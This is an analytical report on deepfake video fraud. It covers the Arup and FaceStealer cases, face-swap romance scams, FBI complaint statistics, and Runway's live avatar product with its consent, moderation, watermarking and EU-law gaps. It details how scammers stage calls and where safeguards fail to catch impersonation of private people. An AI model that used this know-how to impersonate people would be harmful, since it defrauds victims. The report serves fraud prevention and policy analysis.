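In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British design and engineering firm, sent scammers about HK$200 million (roughly US$25 million) after joining a video conference. The people on screen looked like the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. Police did not name the company at first, but Fortune (2024) identified it that May.

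Baron Chan, an acting senior superintendent of police, told reporters that the scammers had made the videos in advance from material on YouTube and that the videos involved no dialogue with the victim (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). In June 2024, Hong Kong's security secretary gave legislators the same account in a written reply, *Combating frauds involving deepfake*. The investigation was still open then, so this account was not a final finding.

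The scam began with an email, supposedly from the chief financial officer in the UK, about confidential transactions. The employee had doubts, but according to China Daily (2024), they faded when he saw the executive and the colleagues on screen. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the fake executive spent most of the meeting giving instructions and ended it in a hurry. The scammers then sent further payment instructions by instant message. The money had left in 15 transfers by the time the police heard about the scam.

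The recording had to show what looked like a known executive giving orders for a short time. The scammers picked a situation in which a one-way conversation seemed natural, since a senior executive explaining a secret deal might well do all the talking. The employee could ask questions afterward by message, and a person could type the replies. Recordings also made it easy to fill the meeting with colleagues, whereas face swaps would have required a performer for every extra participant who spoke.

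A second case suggests that scammers can use a recording for longer than a hurried briefing. In May 2024, a staff member at a multinational trading company got a WhatsApp message from a fake chief financial officer and joined a video conference that ran for nearly 30 minutes. The police believe the scammer altered public videos and played them during the meeting. The company lost almost HK$4 million, about US$500,000. The Hong Kong government does not say whether the staff member tried to ask a question, so this case is weaker evidence than the Arup case that a victim will accept a fake that can't respond.

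Recorded fakes do not seem to accomplish much on their own. Between November 2023 and May 2024, Hong Kong police counted 21 online deepfake clips that impersonated officials or celebrities, but had received no reports of anyone losing money as a direct result. Some victims may not have reported their losses, and platforms took the clips down at the police's request. Still, the contrast with Arup fits the argument that the face is only one part of a scam. The Arup scammers used their recording on one chosen employee as part of a story they had prepared for him, then followed up in writing.

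### FaceStealer

A later scheme mostly showed victims real people rather than deepfakes. In November 2026, the FBI warned of a North Korean operation it calls FaceStealer, whose hackers had stolen more than $400 million in cryptocurrency over 18 months. The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026) describes how they use genuine footage of earlier victims to deceive those victims' contacts.

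The hackers start with an account they have taken over, often on Telegram. They write to someone the owner knows and suggest a video meeting, perhaps to catch up or to discuss an investment. Because they can read the owner's old chats, they can tailor the invitation to past conversations. The meeting link leads to an imitation of Zoom or Microsoft Teams that the hackers control. There the target sees the owner on screen, often with other participants. The footage is real video that the hackers secretly recorded through the owner's webcam while the owner was waiting for an earlier fake meeting to start.

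The supposed friend then writes in the meeting's chat that the others can't hear the target, and suggests a fix that installs malicious software. The hackers can now steal the target's cryptocurrency, take over the target's accounts and use the new webcam recording to approach the next person.

The supposed audio fault helps explain why the people on screen aren't having a conversation, and it gives the target a reason to install the software. A live avatar that chatted fluently would weaken that reason, so the hackers would need another pretext. Live generation therefore might not improve this scheme much, even if it were free.

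Genuine footage also has an advantage over generated video because it shows the person's real face, which can't drift. Each successful attack adds a recording to the hackers' library for use in the next one. The FBI seized more than 900 of these videos.

The hackers have begun to add deepfakes of well-known people in the cryptocurrency industry, made from public photos and videos. This lets them impersonate people whose webcams they have never recorded. The FBI notes that such a deepfake only has to be good enough to pass as webcam video, and that the scheme still relies "overwhelmingly" on genuine recordings. The Justice Department (2026) nonetheless described the campaign as "Super Intelligence-Enabled", using the FBI alert's term for AI. That label fits only a small part of the video-call operation.

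Earlier in 2026, the hackers drew the maintainer of a significant open-source JavaScript library into a fake Teams meeting that showed at least one person the maintainer recognized. They then used the maintainer's access to plant malicious code that other developers could have downloaded, according to Otto. The maintainer's technical skill did not prevent this, perhaps because a familiar face and a broken microphone did not look like a technical attack.

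The $400 million cannot be attributed to the videos alone, because the hackers also used stolen accounts, private chat histories, a convincing imitation of Zoom and malicious software. In several cases they waited months, or more than a year, for a victim's balance to grow before they took it. The total excludes the theft of more than $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which US officials discussed in the same announcement. An FBI agent told Greig (2026, *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*) that it was unclear whether FaceStealer had any role in that attack.

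In both FaceStealer and the Arup theft, the scammers used a recording to show a face and typed messages to answer the target. This is the best evidence that scammers can manage without live generation, because it shows how they can respond to a target even when the video is prerecorded.

### Face swaps in romance scams

Separating the two is harder in a romance scam, where the victim expects the person on screen to talk back. Scammers have solved this problem with face swaps, in which a human does the talking.

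In October 2024, Hong Kong police announced the arrest of 27 people in a ring that had taken about HK$360 million (US$46 million) from men across Asia. Lo's *Hong Kong fraudsters use deepfake tech to swindle love-struck men* reports that members swapped their faces for those of attractive women on video calls. Dark Reading's *Hong Kong Crime Ring Swindles Victims Out of $46M* (2024) describes the face swaps as real-time deepfakes and adds that the scammers altered their voices. Most of the scammers were men, according to The Standard.

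The scam usually began with a text from a woman who claimed to have added the wrong number. An online romance followed, and then an invitation to invest through a fake cryptocurrency platform. CTV News' *Deepfake romance scam raked in US$46 million from men across Asia* reports that video calls convinced the men that the relationship was real. Many victims realized they had been scammed only when they tried to withdraw their money.

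The software's task was easier here than it would have been at Arup, because the men had never met the woman and could not compare the face on screen with one they remembered. The software only had to show the same attractive woman on every call, and a human performer did everything else. The performers also had a training manual on how to tailor a persona to each victim, invent past hardships and plan trips with them. The whole operation took in US$46 million, and the police did not say how much of that depended on the calls.

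The larger operations that Gressel and colleagues studied also use people who briefly stand in for the supposed lover on occasional video calls. The researchers call AI-made faces and voices "routine", meaning that at least 75% of the 34 insiders interviewed since mid-2024 reported them. That category covers images as well as calls, so the figure does not show that three-quarters of the insiders had worked with live face swaps.

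Scammers also design their characters to avoid awkward questions. One trafficking survivor played a successful woman in the beauty industry, a field the bosses chose because most men would not ask for details about it. With a character like this, scammers have less need for quick, accurate answers, whether in text or on video.

A victim may pay even when the face swap is poor. Geo News' *AI romance scam impersonating Dubai prince ensnares victims* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, describes Maria, a Filipino domestic worker who believed she was in a relationship with the crown prince of Dubai. AFP watched a recording of one WhatsApp video call, in which the prince's image flickered and his lips matched the words, but the voice was not his. Maria still paid 100,000 pesos ($1,625), a year's savings, for a supposed marriage certificate and a "royal membership card".

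She became suspicious when the scammer asked for another 60,000 pesos to book a hotel, not when the picture flickered during the call. She then looked more closely at his Facebook page and saw that the account was based in Nigeria.

It is less certain how the scammer made the video. South China Morning Post's *Fake Dubai prince scam* (2026), which carries the same AFP story, attributes such scams to real-time face swapping in its summary. However, AFP could not establish which tools he used, and the words it quotes from the call, a greeting to "beloved" and thanks for her love and support, could also have been recorded in advance. The case is good evidence that a victim can overlook visible flaws, but it is weaker evidence about live face swaps.

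Some cited cases are older than they look. CaraComp's *Deepfake video call* (2026), a company blog post from September, puts a $622,000 theft in its headline next to a recent police warning from northern India. The theft took place in Inner Mongolia. The post doesn't date it and cites another company's blog. It is probably a 2023 case from the city of Baotou, so it doesn't add to the evidence for 2026.

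Scammers can also use face swaps to try to pass a company's identity checks. From September 2022 to July 2023, a Hong Kong group used stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for online loans worth HK$200,000, about US$26,000. Police arrested nine people. The Hong Kong government calls this the first detected case of its kind in the city, but does not say whether anyone at the lenders spoke to the applicants.

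The Arup scammers managed without a responsive face, but the Hong Kong face-swap ring put its staff on camera to provide one, which suggests that responsive video is valuable in romance scams. The ring did not need a model to generate the whole person, because its staff could do the talking.

### The FBI's figures for 2025

Individual cases can't show how common any of this is. The best official count comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, known as IC3, which collects reports from the public. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* records 22,364 complaints with a link to AI and losses of about $893 million. Across all crimes, IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints and recorded losses of $20.9 billion. The AI share is therefore:

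22,364 ÷ 1,008,597 = 2.2% of complaints

$893 million ÷ $20,877 million = 4.3% of losses

Shares vary by type of crime:

| Crime type | All complaints | AI-related | All losses | AI-related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 (6.0%) | $8.65 billion | $632 million (7.3%) |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 (0.5%) | $3.05 billion | $30.3 million (1.0%) |
| Tech and customer support | 47,794 | 574 (1.2%) | $2.13 billion | $19.5 million (0.9%) |
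| Confidence and romance | 23,159 | 626 (2.7%) | $929 million | $19.0 million (2.0%) |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 (0.8%) | $798 million | $7.1 million (0.9%) |
| All complaints to IC3 | 1,008,597 | 22,364 (2.2%) | $20.9 billion | $893 million (4.3%) |

Business email compromise is fraud in which someone poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a company's payments, so a case like Arup's would probably be counted as this type of fraud. Only about 1% of losses from it involve AI, but one more theft of $25 million would have raised the AI-related total by more than 80%.

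The FBI uses "AI Related" as a descriptor, a label it can attach to a complaint about any type of crime. The label covers complaints that report "AI-related information", so it appears to depend largely on what the victim noticed and wrote down. The FBI did not record it in 2023 or 2024, so the figures can't show whether the problem is growing. Stone (2026) notes in *Deepfake Crypto Scams* that the FBI's report, released in April 2026, was the first to include a section on AI.

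The true number is probably higher. All 34 of the scam insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI said their operations used ChatGPT every day, mostly to polish, translate or draft messages. A victim who received those messages would have no reason to mention AI in a complaint. The FBI makes a weaker argument. Investment scams cost victims more than $8 billion, while losses with a reported AI link came to $632 million, and the FBI takes this gap as proof that many victims don't realize how far AI was involved. But the same gap would exist if most investment scams used no AI.

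The FBI's count of AI-related complaints could also be too high, because a complaint that mentions AI doesn't prove that the scammer used it, and someone who fell for an ordinary fake may prefer to blame advanced technology. The crime types in the FBI's AI breakdown add up to only 13,496 complaints, so about 40% of the AI-related complaints have no listed type.

The figures also do not isolate live video. The label covers emails written by chatbots, invented social media profiles, cloned voices and recorded celebrity endorsements. The FBI mentions fake endorsements in video calls but does not say whether they were live or how many there were. It also describes live online job interviews in which the applicant's lips do not match the voice, but it suspects faked voices there, not faked faces. Complaints involving a live deepfake must be some part of the 2.2%, but the report gives no way to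 estimate how large a part.

Undercounting would have to be severe to change the conclusion that most of the money went to scams without AI. If AI-related losses were five times the reported amount, they would still make up only about 21% of the total, and much of that would involve text or voices. This supports the claim that criminals can steal on an enormous scale without live generation. FaceStealer's $400 million over 18 months also supports it. That is about $267 million a year, equal to 30% of the AI-related losses reported to IC3 for 2025, although most of its videos were genuine.

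The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $39,900, almost twice the $20,700 average for all complaints. Investment fraud, where losses are largest, makes up a much bigger share of the AI-related complaints, so the gap doesn't show that AI doubles a scammer's earnings. Within investment fraud, the averages are about $145,100 with AI and $118,500 overall, a difference of 22%. Even this smaller difference could exist because scammers use better tools on richer victims.

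### When a victim insists on a conversation

Scams that succeed without live generation prove that it was unnecessary in those cases, but not that it would be useless in others. Police investigate thefts, so they rarely hear from the employee who asked a fake chief financial officer a question, got no answer and left the meeting. Known cases therefore mostly involve victims who did not test the caller.

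The size of the missing group matters more than it might seem. The gain from a live fake can be written as:

extra victims = targets lost because they insist on a live call × share of them that a live fake would convince

Suppose that a scammer approaches 1,000 people and 20 of them pay. The scammer gives up on another 50 who would have paid but insist on a video call first. If a live fake convinces one in ten of those 50, five more people pay and the scammer's income rises by a quarter. If only five people insist on a call, the same fake adds one victim for every 2,000 people approached, and income rises by 2.5%. In both cases, the scam already worked before live generation existed. These numbers are invented, and we can't get real ones from IC3's complaints, because someone who hangs up in time often has no loss to report.

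The cases suggest where a target's insistence on interaction would matter. It probably matters little in investment fraud that starts with a celebrity's endorsement, since nobody expects to question a celebrity in an advertisement. Investment fraud also has the largest AI-related losses in the FBI's figures. Insistence matters more in company payment fraud. An employee who speaks with the finance chief every week would expect to be able to interrupt, and a recording like the one used at Arup could not respond.

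The argument is harder to judge for fake family emergencies. Scammers already run these scams by phone, sometimes in a cloned voice, and the FBI received reports of more than $5 million in losses to such "distress" scams in 2025. A grandmother who hears what sounds like her grandson crying may not think to ask to see him. If she does ask, a scammer with only a voice clone has to make an excuse. A live video fake would help him at that point, if she believed the face was her grandson's.

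FaceStealer has a similar weak point. *Don't Trust a Familiar Face in a Video Call Scam* (David, 2026) reports that the FBI now advises potential targets to keep their cameras off until they have seen, heard and talked with the person who invited them. A silent recording will not fool a target who follows this advice. The hackers would then need a live fake with a matching voice and a new pretext for the software.

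Scammers can drop people who ask for proof instead of trying to convince them. Gressel and colleagues interviewed operators who screened out anyone with persistent doubts early on and spent their time on more trusting victims. This weakens the case that live generation would transform mass scams, because scammers can easily replace someone who demands a conversation. This reasoning does not apply to a scam against a particular company or wealthy person. If only a few people can approve a $25 million transfer, the scammer can't move on to someone else.

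Live fakes could also become more valuable to scammers as the public learns to distrust recordings. Most of the successful cases come from a period when few people thought to test a familiar face on a call. If people start routinely asking questions, recorded fakes will fail more often, and scammers who can answer on camera will have a larger advantage. David Rand, a Cornell University researcher quoted by Geo News, expects real-time deepfakes to keep improving until nobody can tell whether a remote conversation is real. His forecast covers live deepfakes in general, including face swaps.

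Scammers can also get some of this advantage from face swaps. A scammer with one valuable target can hire a performer, use a face swap and a voice clone, and hold the conversation the target demands. Generated avatars would add most where scammers have no suitable performer, or too few for the calls they want to make.

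## Runway's case for live characters and its safeguards

Legitimate customers also want avatars that need no performer. A company can offer a talking assistant overnight without paying night staff, and a student can repeat an exercise many times without tiring a teacher. Runway argues that such uses justify live characters, and it forbids customers from using them to impersonate anyone. However, its filters are unlikely to recognize a private person whose photo someone else has uploaded.

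### The benefits Runway claims

McDowell argues that eye contact, expression and tone of voice hold attention in a way that text doesn't, so a tutoring session or a support call may go better with a face on screen. McDowell adds that an avatar can work at any hour and in any language, "with infinite patience", which would help a student who wants to practice a conversation a hundred times.

Runway made its fullest case for live characters in a post on 11 May. A character acting as a tutor could notice that a student is confused and change the explanation. Staff could practice with one playing a customer who gets angrier, a nervous interviewee or a manager who rejects their proposal. Runway also suggests using live characters in clinical simulations and to train police to calm a confrontation. Most game characters follow scripted dialogue and recorded lines, but a live one could answer any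 question about the game's world. A store could replace the text box on its support page with a talking figure, perhaps its own mascot.

Practice conversations are the best argument for live generation. A trainee learns by responding to something unexpected, which a recording can't provide, and the exercise works even when the trainee knows the character is artificial. The same is true of games and most tutoring. These uses could continue under a ban on copying real people's faces, since Characters also animates cartoons, animals and invented humans. The ban would mainly affect customers who want an avatar of a real employee, instructor or historical figure.

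Some of Runway's claims go further than the evidence or its own rules. The company calls a responsive tutor "categorically more effective than a static lesson" but cites no study. According to Runway's help page, the company has tested Characters mainly in English, though the product supports other languages. Conversations can last up to 2 minutes in the web app, 5 on the developer platform and 30 in a customer's own product.

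The May post also promises tutoring across "grade levels". Yet Runway's *Usage Policy*, last updated on 6 March, prohibits characters intended for users under 18, which rules out most schoolchildren.

### Evidence of use

By May, Runway had named R/GA and Supersonik as users of Characters, in addition to the BBC and Silverside. Its product page quotes two of the four. Andy Corp, head of product at BBC Studios, praises how quickly Runway's team helped refine an avatar's look, responses and knowledge, and was impressed that it worked so well in a short time. Corp does not say what the avatar did for an audience.

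Eli Mavros, an executive creative director at R/GA, describes an avatar that apparently played the brother of a man named Dick. When Dick's son asked the avatar to name its favorite family member, it chose "my brother Dick". Mavros says everyone teared up. The family presumably knew they were talking to an avatar, so the story suggests that an avatar of a relative can move people even when they know what it is. It isn't evidence that Characters can deceive relatives.

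Both quotes come from Runway's marketing. Agarwal and colleagues analyzed seven weeks of customer sessions, which are better evidence that people use the product, but the researchers measured its speed. Neither the quotes nor the study shows whether students learned more, trainees performed better or customers got their problems solved.

### The rules and who can enforce them

McDowell announced the launch safeguards on 12 March and acknowledged that Runway had not solved the problems they address. Together with the Usage Policy, they cover the following:

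| Subject | Runway's rule or measure |
|---|---|
| Other people's likenesses | No use of a person's image, video or audio without permission |
| Public figures and protected characters | No avatars without authorization |
| Children | No characters with the face or voice of someone under 18, and none intended for users under 18 |
| Advice | No medical, legal or financial advice, and no imitation of therapy or counseling |
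| Fraud | No scams, impersonation or false claims of affiliation |
| Disclosure | Encouraged, and required "in some contexts" |
| Monitoring | Automated and human review, plus red teaming, in which testers try to get around the safeguards |
| Enforcement | Account suspension, and a way for people to report unauthorized use of their likeness |

These rules prohibit impersonating a president or someone's grandson, but a filter is much more likely to catch a fake president because it can compare an uploaded face with known pictures of famous people. It has no such picture of an ordinary grandson, and his photo looks just like one that a customer uploaded with permission.

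Runway's earlier safety work had the same focus. *Foundations for Safe Generative Media* (Ghadiyaram, 2024) described technical safeguards against depicting "known personalities". Text checks have a similar limitation. If a character triggers an error, the help page tells customers to check that its name and personality don't violate the Usage Policy. A celebrity's name might set off such a check, but "Tom, a student who has crashed his car" might not, because it could also describe a character in a training exercise.

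Reporting works poorly for private calls. If a scammer uses an avatar to pose as a woman's grandson, only she sees it, so the grandson doesn't know there is anything to report. By the time she talks to him, she may have sent the money, and she may not know which company's software produced the face.

Runway could address this by asking for proof of consent. For example, the person in the photo could read a randomly chosen sentence on camera, and Runway could compare the recording with the uploaded face and voice. The published steps for creating a character include no such check. In Runway's developer guide, a customer supplies a name, an image, a voice and a description of the personality. Runway may still ask for proof elsewhere, such as when it signs a contract with a large customer.

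Such a check would slow down honest customers, and a teacher could not get consent from a historical figure. McDowell asks what verification Runway should require and how to balance it against ease of use, but answers neither question.

Voluntary industry standards do not close this gap. *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, a set of recommendations from Partnership on AI, recommends that people who create synthetic media be open about how they obtained informed consent. It recommends that toolmakers publish a usage policy and help users disclose synthetic content, but not that they verify consent themselves. Runway's policy of making customers responsible for permission is therefore compatible with these recommendations. Partnership on AI does not audit or certify anyone.

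### Cloned voices and video meetings

In its May technical account, Runway described voice cloning and the ability to join video meetings, which both have ordinary uses. A company might want its mascot to keep the same actor's voice, or its product expert to attend a sales call as an avatar. These features also provide the familiar voice and the way into the meeting that a fraudulent call needs.

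The developer guide specifies an audio sample of 10 seconds to 5 minutes, preferably with little background noise. A short clip from social media could be long enough. The customer names the voice and supplies the recording or a link to it. As with photos, the published steps do not include proof that the speaker agreed.

To send a character to a meeting, the customer pastes the invitation link into a web app, chooses a character and clicks a button. The character typically appears after about five seconds. It joins "as a regular participant" and can read the names on screen and address people by name.

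A visitor who clicks a help icon on a company's website may well assume that the helper is software, but people on a Zoom call generally expect the faces they see to belong to real people.

Runway's guide includes sample instructions for "Lydia Marin", a character who is a new employee attending her first all-hands meeting at Runway. Lydia is nervous, keeps quiet until someone speaks to her and answers greetings in a few words. If someone asks about her background, she describes a job in Barcelona, her move to New York and her attempts to perfect a pasta dish. The instructions do not tell her to mention that she is an AI.

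Colleagues at a Runway demo probably knew that Lydia was a character. But her shyness would also help an impostor, because a character who says little has fewer chances to make a mistake. Gressel and colleagues found that scammers used a similar trick, choosing professions that victims would not ask about. A stranger who sent a character like Lydia to pose as an employee at another company's meeting would violate Runway's ban on false affiliation, but the software would work in the same way.

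Other features could make a scripted character more convincing. A customer can attach text for the character to consult, such as product information. A scammer could use this to supply the names of the victim's relatives and dog. Customers can also change the instructions and opening line for each call, so one avatar can greet every person by name.

### Why moderation has to come early

Because a company can't review live output before the user sees it, McDowell argues that safety systems must be "predictive, not just reactive". The post doesn't explain how Runway's filters predict harm.

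The claim is more true of pictures than of words. Many voice agents write a reply as text before turning it into speech, so a filter could check each sentence before the character says it, though this would make the pause slightly longer. The filter might stop threats or insults, but it would do less against fraud, because a scammer posing as someone's grandson can use a line that would be harmless in a drama lesson, such as "I need money for the hospital."

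Runway therefore has the best chance to prevent impersonation before the call, when a customer uploads a face, clones a voice and writes instructions. It could also look for suspicious patterns, such as an account that makes many characters and sends each to one short meeting. Transcripts, and in some cases recordings, would help its staff investigate afterward.

Runway has less to examine when a customer connects an outside voice agent, such as one from the speech company ElevenLabs. The agent processes the user's speech and generates the spoken reply, while Runway supplies only the moving face, so a ban on financial advice is harder to enforce. In an ElevenLabs session, the customer can't send Runway a personality or opening script because those instructions stay with the agent. Runway still receives the audio and could analyze it, but the developer guide doesn't describe any such check.

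Ghadiyaram's figures give some idea of how accurate automated moderation was in 2024. In Runway's own test, its visual filter caught 88% of harmful material (its recall) and wrongly flagged 2.8% of harmless material. The best outside product Runway tried caught 79% and wrongly flagged 5.6%. Runway's filter had an F1 score, which combines recall with precision, of 83%. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful, and the other two figures imply its value:

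0.83 = (2 × precision × 0.88) ÷ (precision + 0.88), so precision ≈ 0.79

About one flag in five was therefore a mistake. That proportion would be much higher if harmful uploads were rare. If customers uploaded 100,000 images and 100 were harmful, a filter with these error rates would catch 88 of the harmful images but also flag about 2,800 harmless ones, so only 3% of its flags would be correct. Blocking every flagged image would anger thousands of honest customers, and having staff review each one would take time.

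The test also addressed a different problem, which was whether the filter could spot inappropriate images and videos. Even a perfect version of that filter would let through a smiling portrait of someone's grandson, because the portrait contains nothing inappropriate.

### How real Runway says its characters are

Runway played down the realism of its characters in a March safety post but promoted it in its marketing. In the post, McDowell offered the reassurance that few people would believe they were talking to a real person. Three days earlier, Runway had advertised customer support characters that "feel human", and its product page later offered "lifelike" avatars and conversations that "feel live".

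The two are not strictly contradictory, because a customer can find an avatar lifelike and still know that it is software. None of these pages reports a test in which people had to decide whether a character was human, so they can't show that McDowell was wrong or that the characters have since become more deceptive.

The two-second response delay somewhat supports McDowell's view, because a pause that long could still expose a character. But cloned voices and meeting invitations have since removed two other clues, and people on Zoom often blame pauses on the connection.

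### Watermarks and provenance records

Runway could make its video traceable with watermarks or provenance records, even if it can't prevent every misuse. A watermark is a signal hidden in the picture or sound that software can detect but people don't notice. A provenance record is information attached to a file about where it came from, often with a digital signature that reveals tampering. The best-known standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA).

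Ghadiyaram wrote in October 2024 that Runway had adopted the C2PA standard and added invisible watermarks to "every Runway generation". At the time, Runway's tools produced finished clips. Characters came out 17 months later, and the Characters developer guide does not mention a watermark or provenance record for live streams. The 2024 statement may also cover live streams, but Runway's published material on Characters doesn't confirm this.

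Provenance records work poorly on live calls because a record normally travels with a file, while a person on Zoom receives a stream that the meeting software has compressed again. A watermark in the picture is more likely to survive because it is part of what the camera window shows. But the grandmother would benefit only if her meeting software checked for Runway's watermark and warned her during the call. Otherwise, the watermark would mainly help investigators who later obtained a recording.

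### What EU law requires

The European Union now requires companies to make live AI characters identify themselves as AI. The rule is in Article 50 of the AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect six days earlier, postponed some other deadlines, but the law firm Cobalt notes that the August date for Article 50 still stood.

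The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) give its interpretation of the article. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems and offer them under their own name, from deployers, which use them professionally. Runway is a provider, and a store that puts a character on its support page is a deployer. A company that builds its own branded product on Runway's service may also count as a provider.

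| Part of Article 50 | Who must comply | What it requires for a live character |
|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Provider | Design the system so that people learn they are interacting with AI |
| 50(2) | Provider | Mark the output in a way software can read, and make it detectable as AI-generated |
| 50(4) | Deployer | Disclose that a deepfake is artificial |

Under the first rule, people must be told that they are dealing with AI no later than the start of the conversation. Neither a line in the terms of use nor an invisible watermark is enough. The European Commission also expects a system to identify itself when asked what it is, and thinks repeated reminders will probably be needed in riskier settings, such as conversations with elderly people or about financial advice.

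Providers don't have to inform people when the use of AI is obvious, but the guidelines limit this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". Even if few people would be fooled, as McDowell believes, that would probably not meet this standard. The Commission also says providers can't rely on the exception if the public includes vulnerable people for whom the use of AI is less obvious.

The marking rule gave providers of systems already on the market before 2 August longer to comply, until 2 December 2026, and Characters had launched in March. The Commission says live content may be exempt if marking is technically infeasible, viewers know it is AI-generated and nobody records, stores or shares it. Runway would struggle to use that exemption for every call because customers can download recordings. According to the law firm PLMJ, a voluntary EU code offers ways to comply, including signed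 metadata and a watermark that is hard to remove.

How much the first rule hinders scammers depends on how providers implement it. If Runway put a visible notice in every video stream and did not let customers switch it off, a scammer would have to crop or cover it before the victim saw the picture. A scammer could omit the notice if Runway left it to the customer's instructions. Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, give a large company a reason to choose the stronger design, but they do little to deter a criminal gang that hides its identity.

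Face swaps probably fall outside the first rule, because the victim is talking with a human who uses AI as a tool. The software's provider must still mark the output, and the guidelines mention face replacement by name. But the duty to tell the victim falls on the person using the software. The Act exempts purely personal use, which does not include activities that regularly bring in money, so this duty applies to professional scammers.

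## Whether scammers can obtain live generation

Laws and company rules have the most effect on scammers who need a company's service, so it matters who else can run live video. Runway was already selling live avatars online when New Atlas reassured its readers that scammers couldn't run live video yet. New Atlas pointed out that the San Jose demo ran on a machine with 72 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs (the chips that generate the video), which was a fair point about the demo model only. Six months later, another company released a simpler kind of live avatar that runs on a gaming PC.

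### What the demo's hardware implies

The whole machine has 72 GPUs, but one video stream may have needed only a few of them. Runway has not said how many the demo used. Its January announcement about the same type of machine gives the computing power of each GPU but no figure for a single stream. Runway wrote in a September post that real-time video has to run on hardware "shared across concurrent sessions", which suggests that a stream does not normally occupy an entire machine.

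Characters offers a rough comparison. Runway splits its diffusion model across four GPUs, according to Amplify Partners, and runs the decoder on separate hardware. If the decoder takes one more GPU and the demo model needed the same number, the demo used:

5 ÷ 72 = 7% of the machine

The machine could then have run 14 streams at once. The demo's actual share of the machine could be smaller, because Rubin GPUs are newer and faster, or larger, because the demo model may be bigger than the one in Characters.

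A scammer might not have to buy such a machine. RCTV reported in March that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle would offer Rubin machines through their cloud services from the second half of 2026, so a customer could rent one for a few hours at a time. The scammer would still need the model, and Runway did not announce a release at the demo.

### Buying live video from Runway

Customers of Characters don't need special hardware, because the video arrives over the internet. Runway rents computing power for the service. Modal (2026), a cloud company, announced on 26 March that it runs Characters on groups of GPUs in many regions. It also said that thousands of organizations were using the product 17 days after launch, and that any developer or business could sign up.

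Runway's *API Pricing & Costs* gives prices in credits, which cost one cent each. A live avatar costs two cents to start and then 20 cents a minute.

A scammer using Runway would save no money by choosing recorded video over live video. Runway charges 20 cents a minute for live avatars. Recorded video of the same avatars costs the same, at one credit for every three seconds, plus a fee if Runway has to turn a script into speech. Ordinary clips from Gen-4.5 cost 12 credits a second, or $7.20 a minute, which is 36 times the price of a live avatar.

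Customers create an account and buy credits in Runway's developer portal. Runway's public documentation describes no identity check, and McDowell's list of launch safeguards does not include one. Paying by card would normally leave a record of the customer's name, though a criminal might use a stolen card.

Hosted access is easy to get, but it leaves scammers dependent on Runway. The company can suspend their accounts, its filters might reject the characters they try to use, and its records could help the police.

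### Avatars that run on a gaming card

A scammer who ran the video software on his own computer would avoid those filters and records. In September 2026, the avatar company Avaturn Live released AVTR-1, a system for live conversations with an avatar made from one portrait. The paper *AVTR-1* (Kravtsov, Ziganshin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system works and how fast it runs on different GPUs.

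AVTR-1 needs far less computing power than Runway's models because it doesn't generate the whole picture. It analyzes the portrait once and stores the person's appearance. For each new frame, a model processes the audio from both sides of the conversation and predicts 42 numbers, three for how the head is turned and 39 for the brows, eyes and mouth. Other software then warps the stored face to match those numbers and pastes it back into the original picture.

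By comparison, a 720p frame contains about 2.8 million color values (1,280 × 720 pixels, with three values each). Runway's models work on compressed frames, so they don't predict every value directly. But they still have to generate the whole picture, including hair, clothes, hands and background, and keep it consistent as the person moves.

AVTR-1 makes five frames at a time, enough for 200 milliseconds of video. A GPU can keep up with a live call only if it finishes each group in less time than that:

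| GPU | Type | Time to first frame | Time for 200 ms of video | Speed relative to playback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Data center | 54 ms | 91 ms | 2.20× |
| RTX 4060 Ti | Gaming | 99 ms | 162 ms | 1.24× |
| RTX 3070 | Gaming | 94 ms | 180 ms | 1.11× |
| RTX 3060 Ti | Gaming | Not given | 207 ms | 0.97× |
| RTX 4060 | Gaming | Not given | 232 ms | 0.86× |

The RTX 3070, a gaming card from 2020, finishes each group with only 20 milliseconds to spare, so the picture might stutter if the card had other work to do. The two slowest cards run below live speed.

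The first-frame times are similar to the figure of under 100 milliseconds from Runway's demo, but AVTR-1 was warping a stored face, while Runway's model was generating a full HD picture. Kravtsov and colleagues also measured these times offline, on a single group of frames.

In live conversations, AVTR-1 added an average of 0.39 seconds to each reply with one commercial voice agent and 0.45 seconds with another. Kravtsov and colleagues estimate a total response delay of 1.76 seconds, including 1.09 seconds for the voice agent. That is somewhat shorter than the 2.15 seconds in Runway's May figures for Characters, but the estimate relies mostly on published figures for typical components and assumes a very short network delay.

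### Open models that generate the whole picture

*Omni-LiveAvatar* (Zhu, Ge and colleagues, August 2026) is closer to Runway's approach. It generates the whole picture, and the speech as well. The researchers started with LTX-2, a large video model that makes 0.6 frames a second, and retrained it to generate in a few steps without using later frames. On one H200, a data-center GPU, the retrained model produced 19.57 frames a second for five-second clips and 21.99 for minute-long videos. The researchers call this real time, although Characters plays at 24 frames a second. Each frame is 512 × 768 pixels, about 43% as many as 720p.

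The published version of Omni-LiveAvatar invents a person from a written description instead of working from a photograph, so it would be little use for impersonating someone's grandson. It might be enough for a romance scam, where the victim has never met the person on screen.

It would also be slow to respond. The model works on four one-second blocks of video at a time, and each block needs four rounds of processing before it is ready. At the reported speed, new words would probably take about four seconds to reach the screen. Zhu and colleagues tested videos of up to a minute, but not conversations.

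Another system, InteractiveAvatar, starts from a photograph and answers a user's speech. Song, He and colleagues (2026) report in *InteractiveAvatar* that it generates 26.68 frames a second at 1,024 × 576 pixels on H100 data-center GPUs. The first frame of a reply takes about 2.6 seconds, including 1.6 seconds to produce the spoken answer. The avatar can also perform simple actions, such as glancing at a watch when asked the time. Its picture may deteriorate in long videos or when the person moves a lot.

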